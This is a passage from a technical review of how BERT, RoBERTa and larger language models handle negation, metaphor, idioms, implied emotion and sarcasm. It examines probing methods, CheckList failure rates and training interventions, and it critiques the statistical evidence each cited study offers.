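BERT evidently responds to "not", but a changed prediction isn't necessarily correct, and BERT's top word stayed the same in roughly half of the pairs or more. Shivagunde and colleagues also calculated that the original negation set had a statistical power of 0.01 for telling the two best models apart, so it would almost never detect the difference between them. People find these blanks difficult too. Their one-word answers matched the target in 58.5 per cent of the template sentences they saw and 45.5 per cent of the GPT-3 ones.

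### Negation in sentiment classifiers

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method borrowed from software testing. It can show how a fine-tuned classifier, such as one that sorts customer reviews, handles "not". A tester picks one ability, writes a template such as "I didn't [positive verb] the [thing]", fills it with many words, and counts how often the classifier fails.

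They applied it to BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on SST-2 film reviews. The models were 92.7 and 94.8 per cent accurate on SST-2. Each row below gives one example from a test and the failure rate for the whole test.

| Example | Correct label | BERT fails | RoBERTa fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | Not negative | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Not negative | 84.8% | 7.2% |
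| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Negative | 74.0% | 30.2% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | Negative | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty." | Negative | 38.8% | 30.0% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | Positive | 18.8% | 11.0% |

A classifier that ignored negation would fail nearly all of the first four tests. BERT was mostly right when "not" stood next to the adjective, but mostly wrong when the two were further apart or the negation came last. RoBERTa handled "but it wasn't" well, but did no better than BERT when the negation was a one-word answer to a question. The last two tests don't contain "not" and require a reader to work out whose opinion counts and when the speaker held it, which is close to pragmatics in the sense used in the software engineering studies.

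BERT correctly classified 91.5 per cent of the SST-2 sentences that contain a negation, and RoBERTa 93.9 per cent. The failures in the table are not apparent from these scores, probably because ordinary reviews contain few sentences built like the one about Tuesday. Many negations in reviews may also leave the opinion unchanged, as Barnes and colleagues found in their data.

CheckList tests based on a single template can produce very high or very low failure rates that are weak evidence about other wordings. The test sentences are also about airlines, while the classifiers were trained on film reviews. One negation test is misleading because SST-2 has no neutral examples, so the test mostly measures the missing label. BERT failed on 98.4 per cent of sentences like "This aircraft is not private", whose correct label is neutral, but it also failed on 94.6 per cent of neutral sentences without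 a negation.

Ettinger's 0 per cent and the 13.2 per cent failure rate on "The food is not poor" come from the same kind of model, so a model can fail a fill-in-the-blank test without failing in the same way as a classifier. Adding "not" often makes little difference to which word is likely to come next, but it often reverses the polarity of a review, so fine-tuning strongly favours using it. Fine-tuning also adjusts all the encoder's weights. Lialin and colleagues tested 29 models on a puzzle about which of three people is the oldest. Hardly any beat a trivial baseline when filling in the blank, but most solved the puzzle perfectly or almost perfectly after training on examples.

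### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers freeze the encoder's weights, run labelled sentences through the encoder, and fit the probe to predict the labels from the resulting vectors alone. The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* also calls fill-in-the-blank tests probes, but in the following sections, as in most of this research, the word means a classifier trained on vectors.

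Edge probing is a common design for questions about single words or phrases. It shrinks each word's vector to 256 numbers, combines the vectors from the encoder's layers, and gives the classifier only the vectors for the words in question. When the classifier labels "won" as metaphorical or literal in "We won the argument", it receives only the vector for "won", so any information about "argument" must have reached that vector through self-attention.

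A probe trained on thousands of labels might learn the task by itself, so high accuracy could come from the probe or from the encoder. One check is to repeat the experiment with an encoder whose weights are random. This encoder hasn't been trained on any text, but it still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn that "won" is usually metaphorical. Only the improvement over this baseline is evidence of something the encoder learned in pretraining.

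Another check, minimum description length (MDL), takes account of how much effort the probe needs. It treats the labels as a message from a sender to a receiver. Both have the sentences and the vectors, but only the sender has the labels. Without the vectors, sending each label takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels, so $N$ labels take $N \log_2 K$ bits. If a probe predicts the correct label with probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is about 0.32 bits when $p = 0.8$.

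The probe has to learn from labels that the sender has already sent, and those aren't free. Suppose there are 1,000 labels of two kinds. The first 100 cost one bit each. A probe trained on these makes the next 200 cheaper, at an average of 0.8 bits, and a probe trained on all 300 brings the last 700 down to 0.5 bits. The total is 100 + 160 + 350, or 610 bits. The result is usually expressed as compression:

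$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{MDL}}$$

In this example, compression is 1,000 / 610, or 1.64. A value of 1 means the vectors didn't help. If two encoders lead to the same final accuracy but one needs far fewer labels, that one has the higher compression.

### Metaphor

*Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models* (Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh, 2022) used both methods to test whether encoders represent metaphor. The probe classified a given word as metaphorical or literal, and half of the examples in each dataset were metaphorical. Two of the datasets, both called VUA, come from the British National Corpus. LCC consists mostly of web text, and TroFi of newspaper sentences containing one of 51 verbs.

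| Dataset | Random network, accuracy | BERT, accuracy | RoBERTa, accuracy | RoBERTa, compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCC (English) | 74.9% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 1.96 |
| VUA, all word types | 65.9% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 1.48 |
| VUA, verbs | 66.0% | 78.3% | 78.9% | 1.34 |
| TroFi | 67.3% | 68.6% | 68.5% | 1.09 |

On three of the datasets, the trained encoders scored 12 to 16 percentage points higher than the random network, so pretraining clearly gives them some information about metaphor. ELECTRA, whose pretraining task DeBERTaV3 later adopted, scored slightly higher still on these three. On TroFi, the gain was only about one point, well within the margin of error of nearly three points for 1,096 test sentences.

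BERT may still represent metaphorical verbs despite the failed probe on TroFi. Mao, Lin and Guerin (2021), in *Combining Pre-trained Word Embeddings and Linguistic Features for Sequential Metaphor Identification*, reached an accuracy of 88.4 per cent on TroFi with frozen vectors from BERT and two older models. Their network was larger than a probe and read the vectors of the whole sentence. The comparison isn't exact, because they used 3,737 hand-labelled sentences, while Aghazadeh and colleagues used 5,482, whose labels may be less reliable. But it shows the risk of concluding too much from a failed probe, since the information may be in the vectors of other words or in a form that a small classifier can't extract.

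Compression mostly rose over the first three to six of the 12 layers and then fell. Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted this because, to recognise a metaphor, a model has to compare a word's basic meaning, such as winning a war, with what the sentence is about, such as an argument. The lowest layers contain little context, and in the highest layers context has largely replaced the basic meaning. An affect classifier normally takes its summary vector from the last layer, well above the layers where the probes could most easily extract metaphor information, although fine-tuning can change what reaches the last layer.

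A model can also recognise a metaphor without understanding it. A perfect metaphor probe would detect that "swamp" is not literal in "This codebase is a swamp", but not that the programmer is frustrated. In 2016, Mohammad and colleagues studied whether metaphorical wording carries more emotion than literal wording. Even if it always did, detecting a metaphor would show only that some emotion was likely. A classifier would still need the metaphor's meaning to tell joy from anger.

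Their sentences are also useful because they cover 453 verbs in only 647 dictionary examples, so a model can learn very little about which verbs are usually metaphorical. About half of the sentences are metaphorical, so guessing would be right about half the time, but Mao and colleagues' network classified 80 per cent of the sentences correctly. That is better evidence that a model responds to context than a score on TroFi, where each verb occurs dozens of times.

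### Idioms and the meaning of a figure of speech

Researchers often test how models interpret figurative language by asking them whether one sentence follows from another. *Meta4XNLI* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2024) reviews these tests. One of them, IMPLI, covers both idioms and metaphors and has about 24,000 automatically built sentence pairs and 1,831 checked ones. In pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, a literal paraphrase replaces the figurative expression. In the others, an invented, incorrect literal meaning replaces it. For example, "I'm over the moon" might be paired with "I'm delighted" in the first case and "I'm in space" in the second.

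Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri object that sentences built like this are artificial and can mislead researchers about a model's ability. In another dataset, "Money is a murderer" implies that money is bad, and "Money is a helpful stranger" implies that it is good. A model can solve both by associating "murderer" with bad and "helpful" with good, without interpreting either comparison. An affect classifier that relied on the same word associations would also get many metaphors right, but it would fail on the film review that praised a sleeping pill for working wonders.

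Idiom probes have a similar problem. If "over the moon" appears in both the training and test sentences, the probe can memorise that it is an idiom. The test should use idioms absent from the training data, along with sentences that use the same words literally. For affect classification, it would be more useful to label the emotion than to label the phrase as idiomatic. If a probe trained on plain statements of joy and anger correctly classified "over the moon", the encoder would have to represent the idiom's meaning, or at least its associations.

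### Implied emotion in generative models

Keeman tried something like this with implied emotion. The study used an earlier set of 96 short stories without emotion words, 12 for each of eight emotions, and 96 neutral versions. It tested three generative models, which predict the next word from the preceding ones, rather than encoders. Each model came in a base version, which was only pretrained, and an instruct version, which was trained further to follow instructions. The smallest has 1.2 billion parameters, about 11 times as many as BERT-base.

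Keeman trained logistic regression probes on every layer to separate emotional from neutral stories and, in another test, to tell the eight emotions apart. The scores are AUROC values, which, like the Mann–Whitney results for the later stories, measure how often an emotional story scores higher than a neutral one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. In all six models, the probes separated emotional from neutral stories with scores of 0.999 or 1.000, and could do so within the first 38 per cent of the layers.

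The next table gives the scores for distinguishing the eight emotions. The comparison texts were 80 event descriptions that contained emotion words. The last column gives scores for a probe trained on those texts and tested on the stories.

| Model | With emotion words | Without emotion words | Trained with, tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 |
| Llama 1B, instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 |
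| Llama 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 |
| Llama 8B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 |
| Gemma 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 |
| Gemma 9B, instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 |

Without emotion words, AUROC fell by 1.1 to 6.6 per cent, with the smallest falls in the larger models. These small losses may understate the effect, because AUROC can stay high even when a model ranks several stories wrongly. At 0.933, about six of the 84 stories about other emotions score higher for grief than a typical story about grief. Keeman compares the results with 12.5 per cent, which is the chance level for accuracy with eight labels but not for AUROC.

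The last column is the most relevant to affect classification, because an ordinary classifier also learns mainly from texts with emotion words and then has to classify texts without them. Its scores are lower but well above 0.5. The models therefore represent grief in a story about an untouched plate and an urn at least partly as they represent grief in "I was devastated". These scores are far higher than the DistilRoBERTa classifier's 5.2 per cent accuracy on similar stories, but the two results differ in almost every respect, including the models, the labels and the measure.

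The base models are strong evidence against the narrow version of the argument, that a model trained only on text has no usable information about feelings the words don't state. These models had seen only text and had no emotion labels until Keeman trained the probes. But the stories are about a character's feelings, and a sarcastic programmer's annoyance may be harder to represent. BERT may also lack this information, since it is much smaller and saw much less text.

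The perfect separation of emotional and neutral stories should be interpreted more cautiously, because Keeman wrote all of these too, and the neutral versions may share wording that a probe can learn. To check that the probes weren't just detecting vivid writing, Keeman tested them on 24 detailed but unemotional texts, and they misclassified none as emotional. The later version of this control set has 48 texts on topics such as a lathe machining brass and a ship in coastal waters. These texts contain few words for human trouble, so they can't show whether the probes respond to emotion or to words like "died". A classifier trained only on the words of the same stories would be a better control.

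Other results suggest that surface wording still matters a great deal. In four of the six models, the vectors clustered more by whether a text contained emotion words than by which emotion it conveyed. Keeman also tested whether stories about the same emotion resembled each other across different topics, such as a bereavement and a ruined career. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but there were too few stories to detect small effects.

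Keeman reviews studies from 2025 and 2026 that looked for emotion information inside language models. Tak and colleagues located it in the middle layers of several generative models and changed the models' answers by altering it. Reichman and colleagues found a small set of emotional dimensions that stayed stable across datasets and languages. Zhang and Zhong reported that emotions were more clearly separated inside the models than in the models' answers, as would be expected if some of the information went unused. According to Keeman, all these studies used texts that contain emotion words, so their probes may have detected the words rather than the emotions. Keeman reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about their own probes, which they built from artificial emotion stories.

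### Information that a classifier doesn't use

A probe can find information that has no effect on a classifier's answers. Suppose that an encoder's summary vector has two numbers. The first is 1 if the text contains praise, and the second is 1 if the praise clashes with the situation. "Great work, everyone" gives (1, 0) and "Great, the build is broken again" gives (1, 1), so a probe that looks at the second number can tell them apart. But if the output layer has learned the weights 2 and 0, both messages get a logit of 2, which a sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88 that the feeling is positive. With the same encoder but output weights of 2 and −4, the build message would get a logit of −2 and a probability of 0.12.

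Ribeiro and colleagues cite a probe, trained by other researchers on BERT's vectors, that recognised names of people, places and organisations with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Yet when Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one person's name for another in tweets about airlines, a fine-tuned BERT changed its sentiment prediction in 6.6 per cent of cases. BERT's vectors evidently encoded that both words were names, but the classifier didn't reliably treat them alike.

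A probe may also learn the labels without much help from the encoder, and control tasks test for this. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. If it scores 88 per cent on metaphor and 60 per cent on the random labels, memorisation is unlikely to explain the metaphor result. A score of 87 per cent on the random labels would make the metaphor result weak evidence that the encoder represents metaphor. For TroFi, a probe would need to memorise only 51 verbs.

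Neither a control task nor MDL can show whether a classifier uses the information. For that, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the answer changes. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction a probe uses to detect sarcasm, they can remove that direction from a text's vector $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

In the example with two numbers, $v$ is (0, 1), and removing it changes the build message from (1, 1) to (1, 0). The classifier with weights 2 and 0 gives the same answer, so it wasn't using the clash. The one with weights 2 and −4 switches from negative to positive, which shows that it was using the clash. Any damage to the vectors might change some answers, so removing a random direction of the same length provides a comparison.

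One of Keeman's two cruder interventions on the generative models switched off a whole layer's attention. In the smallest instruct model, switching off the ninth attention layer lowered accuracy by 52.5 per cent on texts with emotion words and by 91.7 per cent on the stories without them. A layer was critical if switching it off lowered accuracy by more than 20 per cent. Twelve of this model's 16 attention layers were critical for the stories, but only one was critical for the other texts. In the two largest models, no attention layer was critical for either. This suggests that emotion words let a small model skip much of the inference. But switching off a layer's attention also damages everything else the model does with a text, and it would probably damage longer inferences most, whether or not they concerned emotion.

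The other intervention, activation patching, copies the vectors from one text into the model's processing of another. Keeman copied vectors from texts with emotion words into the processing of stories without them. This succeeded in 75 to 87.5 per cent of cases when both texts conveyed the same emotion and in all 17 cases when the emotions differed. Keeman concludes that the vectors carried a general signal that something emotional was happening, which helped the model name the story's own emotion. However, Keeman defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the text that supplied the vectors. By that definition, the 17 successes would show that the vectors carried a specific emotion, which contradicts this conclusion.

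The same methods could test the shortcut explanation for encoders. Researchers could fine-tune RoBERTa for sentiment and train a sarcasm probe on its vectors, using the pairs of sarcastic and sincere texts from the 2022 competition. If the probe detected sarcasm in new pairs but removing its direction from the vectors left the sentiment predictions unchanged, the classifier would not be using information that its vectors contain, and different fine-tuning examples might be enough to fix it. If no probe could detect sarcasm even in the pretrained model's vectors, fine-tuning on new labels could draw on much less information, and a better encoder would be more promising.

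## Experiments that change the training or the input

If a repair aimed at one suspected cause reduces the errors, that is evidence for the cause. But extra training or a luckier random start can also raise a score, so the strength of the evidence depends on how well the comparison with unrepaired models rules out these explanations.

### Extra weight for polar words

After sorting the 67 errors that all six transformers shared, Imran retrained the models to give more weight to words of known polarity. The method looks up each word of a comment in SentiWordNet, a dictionary that scores English words for positive and negative feeling, and lists the polar ones. It multiplies the attention weights for the whole text by 0.75 and those for the polar words by 0.25, then joins the two results end to end. The classifier therefore receives the polar words twice, once within the full text and once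 separately. The two multipliers probably matter little, because an output layer applied to the joined vector can cancel them by learning larger or smaller weights.

For "Great, the build is broken again", the list would contain "great" and probably "broken". The method would make both words more prominent, but the list doesn't show which one reflects the programmer's feeling. For "25 hours gone", the list would be empty or nearly empty. The method can make a classifier use stated feelings more, but it can't help the classifier detect a feeling that no word expresses.

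On the GitHub comments, BERT's macro-averaged F1 rose from 0.591 to 0.621 and DeBERTa's from 0.608 to 0.614. DeBERTa's score rose from 0.605 to 0.633 for joy but fell from 0.736 to 0.680 for love. RoBERTa's macro-averaged F1 on Stack Overflow rose from 0.599 to 0.646, but five-sixths of that gain came from the surprise category, which probably has only about nine examples in the test set.

Such scores can vary between studies. Imran, Chatterjee and Damevski (2023), in *Shedding Light on Software Engineering-specific Metaphors and Idioms*, had earlier fine-tuned the same versions of four of these models on the same 2,000 GitHub comments. BERT scored 0.506 on anger in that study and 0.426 in the later one, before any change to its attention. RoBERTa scored 0.613 and 0.521 on joy. These differences, some of which may come from a different choice of test comments, are larger than most of the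 changes that followed the polarity weighting. The micro-averaged scores differed by at most 0.018 between the two studies, so BERT's micro-averaged gain of 0.034 is harder to attribute to this kind of variation.

Imran also rechecked the 67 shared errors and found that 27 were now classified correctly by at least one of the six retrained models. These included 13 of the 29 general errors and 9 of the 18 involving implicit polarity, but only 3 of the 9 figurative errors and 1 of the 7 classed as pragmatics. The figurative result looks like the expected pattern, though the numbers are too small to rule out chance. The corrections to implicit errors are more suspicious, because there is little in the method that would help with them. If each retrained model had an independent 8 per cent chance of correcting any given error, about 26 of the 67 would be corrected by at least one model. Retraining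 the original models from new random starts would show how many errors disappear without polarity weighting.

If the gain is real, it is more consistent with a shortage of examples than with shortcuts, as the general errors were. A classifier that already relied too much on emotion words should get worse when those words receive more weight.

### Metaphors and idioms with their paraphrases

The 2023 study tried to teach the models figurative language. Annotators read 2,000 sentences from nine GitHub projects and confirmed that 1,661 contained a metaphor or idiom. They then paraphrased each one literally, for example by replacing "hidden bug" with "unseen error". GPT-4 suggested sentences with similar words but a different meaning, and two people chose the best suggestion or wrote their own. For "hidden bug", such a sentence might be about an insect under a leaf.

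Imran and colleagues first tested what the models had learned in pretraining. They averaged the word vectors in each sentence and compared sentences by the cosine similarity of these averages. A model passed if the original sentence was more similar to its paraphrase than to the sentence with a different meaning. BERT passed 86.6 per cent of the time and CodeBERT 79.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But a paraphrase keeps most of the words around the figurative expression, while a sentence with a different meaning, such as one about an insect, changes them. Counting shared words might therefore pass many of these tests too, but the study didn't include that baseline.

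The next step was contrastive fine-tuning, which moves the vectors of some sentences closer together and others further apart. For an original sentence $a$, its paraphrase $p$ and the sentence with a different meaning $n$, the loss is

$$-\ln \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,p)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,p)} + e^{\mathrm{sim}(a,n)}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is about 0.60. If training changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.37. Each set of sentences was used twice, with the original and the paraphrase swapping places. Imran and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the GitHub emotion labels in the usual way.

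RoBERTa improved most, from a micro-averaged F1 of 0.593 to 0.632, a relative gain of 6.66 per cent. The average gain over the four models was 5.2 per cent. BERT detected 39 emotions it had previously missed, but missed 27 it had previously detected. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18 per cent of the time. BERT also produced fewer false positives, which this comparison doesn't count.

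Imran and colleagues didn't score the figurative comments separately, so their study can't show whether those comments account for the gain. The published examples suggest that many of the corrections had other causes. BERT newly recognised joy in a comment that begins "Oh nice!!" and mentions syntax "floating around". Imran and colleagues credit the idiom, but the joy is in "Oh nice!!" and the raised-hands emoji. They credit the metaphor "debugging leftover" for newly recognised anger in another comment, though that comment begins with "Bah". BERT also stopped recognising surprise in "I have currently no clue, but I'll have a look", which contains two idioms.

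The same training also improved the models' predictions of how urgent bug reports were, by 1.6 to 3.7 per cent. That task depends much less on figurative language, so the models may have just become more familiar with how developers write. Imran and colleagues accept that figurative language may not be the only reason for the gains. A control could use the same kind of contrastive training on GitHub sentences without metaphors or idioms. If the figurative sentences helped more, and mostly on figurative comments, this would support the idea that the models had seen too few examples of these expressions.

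### Training on rephrased examples

Sosea and Caragea came closer to testing the shortcut explanation. Besides the test sets that annotators had reworded until BERT failed, they had 500 training examples from each dataset reworded to use fewer emotion words. They kept the usual cross-entropy loss for the original training texts and added a term for the reworded ones:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \sum_i \sum_{j<k} \mathrm{KL}\big(M(r_{ij}),\, M(r_{ik})\big)$$

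Here $r_{ij}$ is the $j$-th rewording of example $i$, and $M$ gives the model's predicted probabilities. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_c p_c \ln \frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose a model gives sadness and joy probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for one rewording, and 0.3 and 0.7 for another. The divergence is 0.53, and training reduces it by making the two predictions more alike. But because the term contains no gold label, the divergence would be zero if both predictions became 0.3 and 0.7, even when the gold label was sadness. As the paper defines it, the term also compares the rewordings only with each other, not with the original text. An example that fooled BERT at the first attempt, as 30 per cent did in the GoEmotions test data, has only one rewording, so it adds nothing to the term.

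The table shows F1 on GoEmotions before and after adding the rewordings. eMLM is a version of BERT pretrained with emotion words hidden more often than other words, so that it had to predict them from context.

| Model | Original test set | After one rewording | Hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.49 → 0.52 | 0.05 → 0.08 |
| RoBERTa | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.48 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
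| eMLM | 0.61 → 0.64 | 0.50 → 0.52 | 0.10 → 0.13 |

BERT's gain on the hardest set is about the same size as the reported spread of its scores (0.029 before and 0.022 after), although Sosea and Caragea call the method extremely effective. The result is better on the hardest CancerEmo texts, where the score rose from 0.09 to 0.15. On the hardest GoEmotions texts, eMLM without rewordings did at least as well as BERT with them. Changing pretraining may therefore help as much as using rewordings in fine-tuning.

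These gains are much smaller than the shortcut explanation predicts, but the test was weak. The 500 examples were a small fraction of the training data, and the loss carried no information about which emotion they expressed. Training on the same examples with their gold labels and ordinary cross-entropy would be a much fairer test, but Sosea and Caragea don't report doing this.

### Emotion training before sarcasm detection

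Another approach is to train an encoder on a related task first. In *Sarcasm Detection in a Disaster Context*, Sosea, Li and Caragea (2023) had crowd workers label 15,000 tweets about three hurricanes. The workers found 820 sarcastic tweets, and the researchers added 820 non-sarcastic ones to balance the dataset. They took BERTweet, an encoder pretrained on tweets, trained it further on other data, replaced its output layer, and then trained it to detect sarcasm.

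| Extra training | F1 for sarcasm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.702 |
| EmoNet: 50,000 tweets with eight emotion labels | 0.732 |
| EmoNet with only positive, negative and neutral labels | 0.662 |
| EmoNet without labels | 0.675 |
| CARER: 50,000 other tweets with eight emotion labels | 0.713 |
| GoEmotions: Reddit comments with emotion labels | 0.665 |
| 15 million unlabelled hurricane tweets | 0.723 |

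This study has better controls than most. The same EmoNet tweets lowered the score when the model saw them without labels or with only polarity labels, so the specific emotion labels seem to have produced the gain. But the researchers tried nine kinds of extra training, and the best of nine results would usually be lower in a new experiment. The other emotion-labelled tweets raised the score by only about one point.

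Sosea and colleagues also compared individual answers on the 400 test tweets. Emotion training corrected 28 errors and introduced 4, a net gain of 24. But the precision and recall figures, averaged over five runs, imply a net gain of only about seven, so the comparison of individual answers probably comes from an unusually good run.

In one corrected tweet, people are "dying in life support in Puerto Rico" while the world is "in a frenzy about football". The anger is obvious even to a reader who misses the sarcasm. Words associated with joy also occur in 34 per cent of the non-sarcastic hurricane tweets but only 18 per cent of the sarcastic ones, a difference that a model trained on emotions could use as a shortcut. Such words are about equally common in both groups in iSarcasm, so repeating the experiment there would help show whether the model relies on this shortcut. Either way, the experiment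 shows that emotion labels can help a model detect sarcasm, whereas a classifier that misreads sarcastic praise needs information about sarcasm to help it identify emotion.

*A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* tested the effect of adding a separate sentiment encoder to the model. The encoder made little difference by itself, but F1 rose by up to 2.9 per cent when the training loss also included a term for incongruity. Sentiment information may not be enough unless training encourages a model to compare it with the rest of the text.

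### Phrases and grammatical roles

Yin, Meng and Chang (2020), in *SentiBERT*, trained BERT on sentiment labels for every phrase in a film review sentence as well as for the whole sentence. A parser splits "Frenetic but not really funny" into nested phrases, and the model combines the vector for each phrase with those of its parts, so it can learn that "really funny" is positive and "not really funny" is negative. Barnes and colleagues had also found that phrase labels helped BERT with negation.

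SentiBERT's advantage was largest where the explanation predicts, on phrases whose sentiment differed from that of both their parts. On these it was about 15 percentage points more accurate than a version of BERT that averaged the word vectors. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned SentiBERT to recognise emotions in conversations, however, F1 rose only from 73.49 to 74.23 per cent. Learning how phrases combine evidently helps with reversals like "not really funny", but these may account for few of the errors in emotion classification.

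A more recent paper, *REFLECT* (Youm, Stocks Natalias and colleagues, 2026), adds grammatical roles, using a program that labels who did what to whom. For emotion, the model selects the words for the event, the person or thing affected, and modifiers such as those of manner or degree. It then uses BERT's summary vector as the query in an attention step over these roles. In the best version, a gate (a set of learned numbers between 0 and 1) controls how much of the result the model adds to the summary vector.

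On GoEmotions, macro-averaged F1 rose from 0.459 to 0.480. About 85 per cent of this gain came from three rare emotions: grief, which rose from 0 to 0.286, relief, from 0.167 to 0.222, and pride, from 0.316 to 0.476. The improvement on grief could be a single correct answer, because a model that finds one of six grief comments and labels no other comments as grief scores 0.286.

Youm and colleagues report that the two models' answers differed significantly for emotion (p = 0.0037) but not for sentiment. They trained each version only once, so the test can't show whether the role-based model would usually score higher if the models were retrained with different random seeds. Two of the four role-based versions also scored below the better BERT baseline on emotion.

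They repeated the comparison on 1,924 text messages from 74 adolescents, who had rated their own emotions. The best role-based version correlated with those ratings at 0.575, compared with 0.569 for BERT. The version that had performed best on GoEmotions correlated at 0.525, the lowest of the six models.

The roles come from the same words that BERT already reads, so they can't supply missing context. If they help, it is probably because BERT wasn't making good use of sentence structure. Shuffling the roles between words would show whether any improvement depends on correct roles or comes from the extra layers alone.

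### Earlier turns of a conversation

Some sarcastic replies make little sense alone. In one Reddit exchange, somebody remarks that people think five tonnes of cocaine isn't a lot, and the reply is "Man, I've seen more than that on a Friday night!" Ghosh, Vajpayee and Muresan (2020), in *A Report on the 2020 Sarcasm Detection Shared Task*, describe a competition in which systems received such replies with all the earlier turns. Half of the 1,800 test replies from each site were sarcastic. These are some of the Reddit results:

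| System | Input | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning combination of BERT models | Reply and varying numbers of earlier turns | 0.834 |
| RoBERTa, large | Reply and all earlier turns | 0.750 |
| RoBERTa, large | Reply and last two turns | 0.716 |
| BERT | Reply only | 0.679 |
| BERT | Reply and earlier turns joined together | 0.603 |
| BERT, large | Reply and the turn before it | 0.585 |

Different teams built these systems, so the scores don't isolate the effect of context. RoBERTa may have done better because it is a stronger model, and the winners also generated extra training examples from unlabelled conversations. They found that turns beyond the third added almost nothing.

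Dong, Li and Choi (2020), who reported the RoBERTa score of 0.750, made a more direct comparison in *Transformer-based Context-aware Sarcasm Detection in Conversation Threads from Social Media*. They report that including the conversation improved on their own baselines by 3.1 per cent on Twitter and 7.0 per cent on Reddit. This supports the missing-context explanation more than Jang and Frassinelli's gains of 1 to 3 points did, but most of the errors remain. Adding turns from an unrelated conversation would test whether the gains came from what people had said rather than from longer inputs or recognising the topic.

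### The author's history

If somebody is often sarcastic, a reader has good reason to doubt their praise. A model given the same information can use it too, but might then ignore the remark itself. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) tested this by giving some models only a user's earlier tweets, without the tweet they had to classify. These models were older neural networks, not pretrained encoders.

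| Best F1 in each group | Hashtag labels | Annotators' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 0.863 | 0.711 |
| Author's history only | 0.922 | 0.546 |
| Tweet and history | 0.934 | 0.739 |

With hashtag labels, the best model given the user's history without the tweet scored higher than the one using the tweet. Adding the tweet to the history improved the score only slightly. The models had apparently learned which people tend to label their tweets as sarcastic. The dataset may be the hashtag collection whose non-sarcastic tweets came from users near Prague. If so, the history could also reveal where a user lived.

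An author's history was much less useful for predicting annotators' labels. When Oprea and Magdy relabelled the same tweets by hashtag, the best history-only score rose from 0.546 to 0.827. This suggests that an author's history helps predict when they mean to be sarcastic, but is much less helpful for predicting when strangers notice it. However, the test set for this comparison had only 62 tweets.

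Plepi and Flek (2021), in *Perceived and Intended Sarcasm Detection with Graph Attention Networks*, did a similar experiment with BERT. They used the dataset that Shmueli and colleagues had built from replies like "I was only being sarcastic", and added more than 10 million earlier tweets by the same users. BERT's F1 was 69.9 per cent from the tweet alone and 73.4 per cent with a vector summarising the user's history. F1 reached 84.2 per cent with a graph that connected users who had interacted and tweets from the same conversation.

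The graph used for that score left out the replies that revealed the sarcasm. Including them raised F1 to 94.5 per cent, but the input then practically contains the answer. The lower score may also have benefited from a weaker hint, because the graph still included replies from people who had taken the remark seriously. Without those replies, F1 was 81.4 per cent. The non-sarcastic tweets had been picked at random, so they may also have had fewer connections to other tweets. Keeping the graph's connections but removing the text of the surrounding tweets would show how much the connections alone reveal about whether a tweet is sarcastic.

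The model with the full graph misclassified about 15 per cent of the tweets with intended sarcasm and 20 per cent of those with perceived sarcasm. Plepi and Flek suggest that perceived sarcasm depends more on the reader, whose history their model doesn't represent in the same detail. Both studies support the missing-context explanation, but mainly for labels based on what writers meant.

A recent Chinese study, *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), shows why a history-only control is still needed. In one example, people are discussing the lack of sunshine in Chengdu, and a user replies with the city's slogan, "the happiest city". The user's history of sarcasm makes a sincere reading unlikely. The study's BERT-based model reached an F1 of 0.915 on sarcastic comments, but its input included each user's past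 rate of sarcasm. A classifier given only this rate might do well without reading the comment. A neural network had also generated the histories from real examples, so the link between a user's history and a comment may be stronger or simpler than it is among real people.

### Background knowledge

Many sarcastic remarks depend on everyday knowledge that neither an author's history nor the earlier conversation supplies. *Does Commonsense help in detecting Sarcasm?* (2021) tried to add this knowledge with COMET, a model that generates likely motives and consequences for an event. For a tweet about going to watch a film about murder, followed by "merry christmas" and a winking face, COMET inferred that the person wants to have fun and gets tired as a result. Both inferences are plausible, but neither mentions the clash between murder and Christmas.

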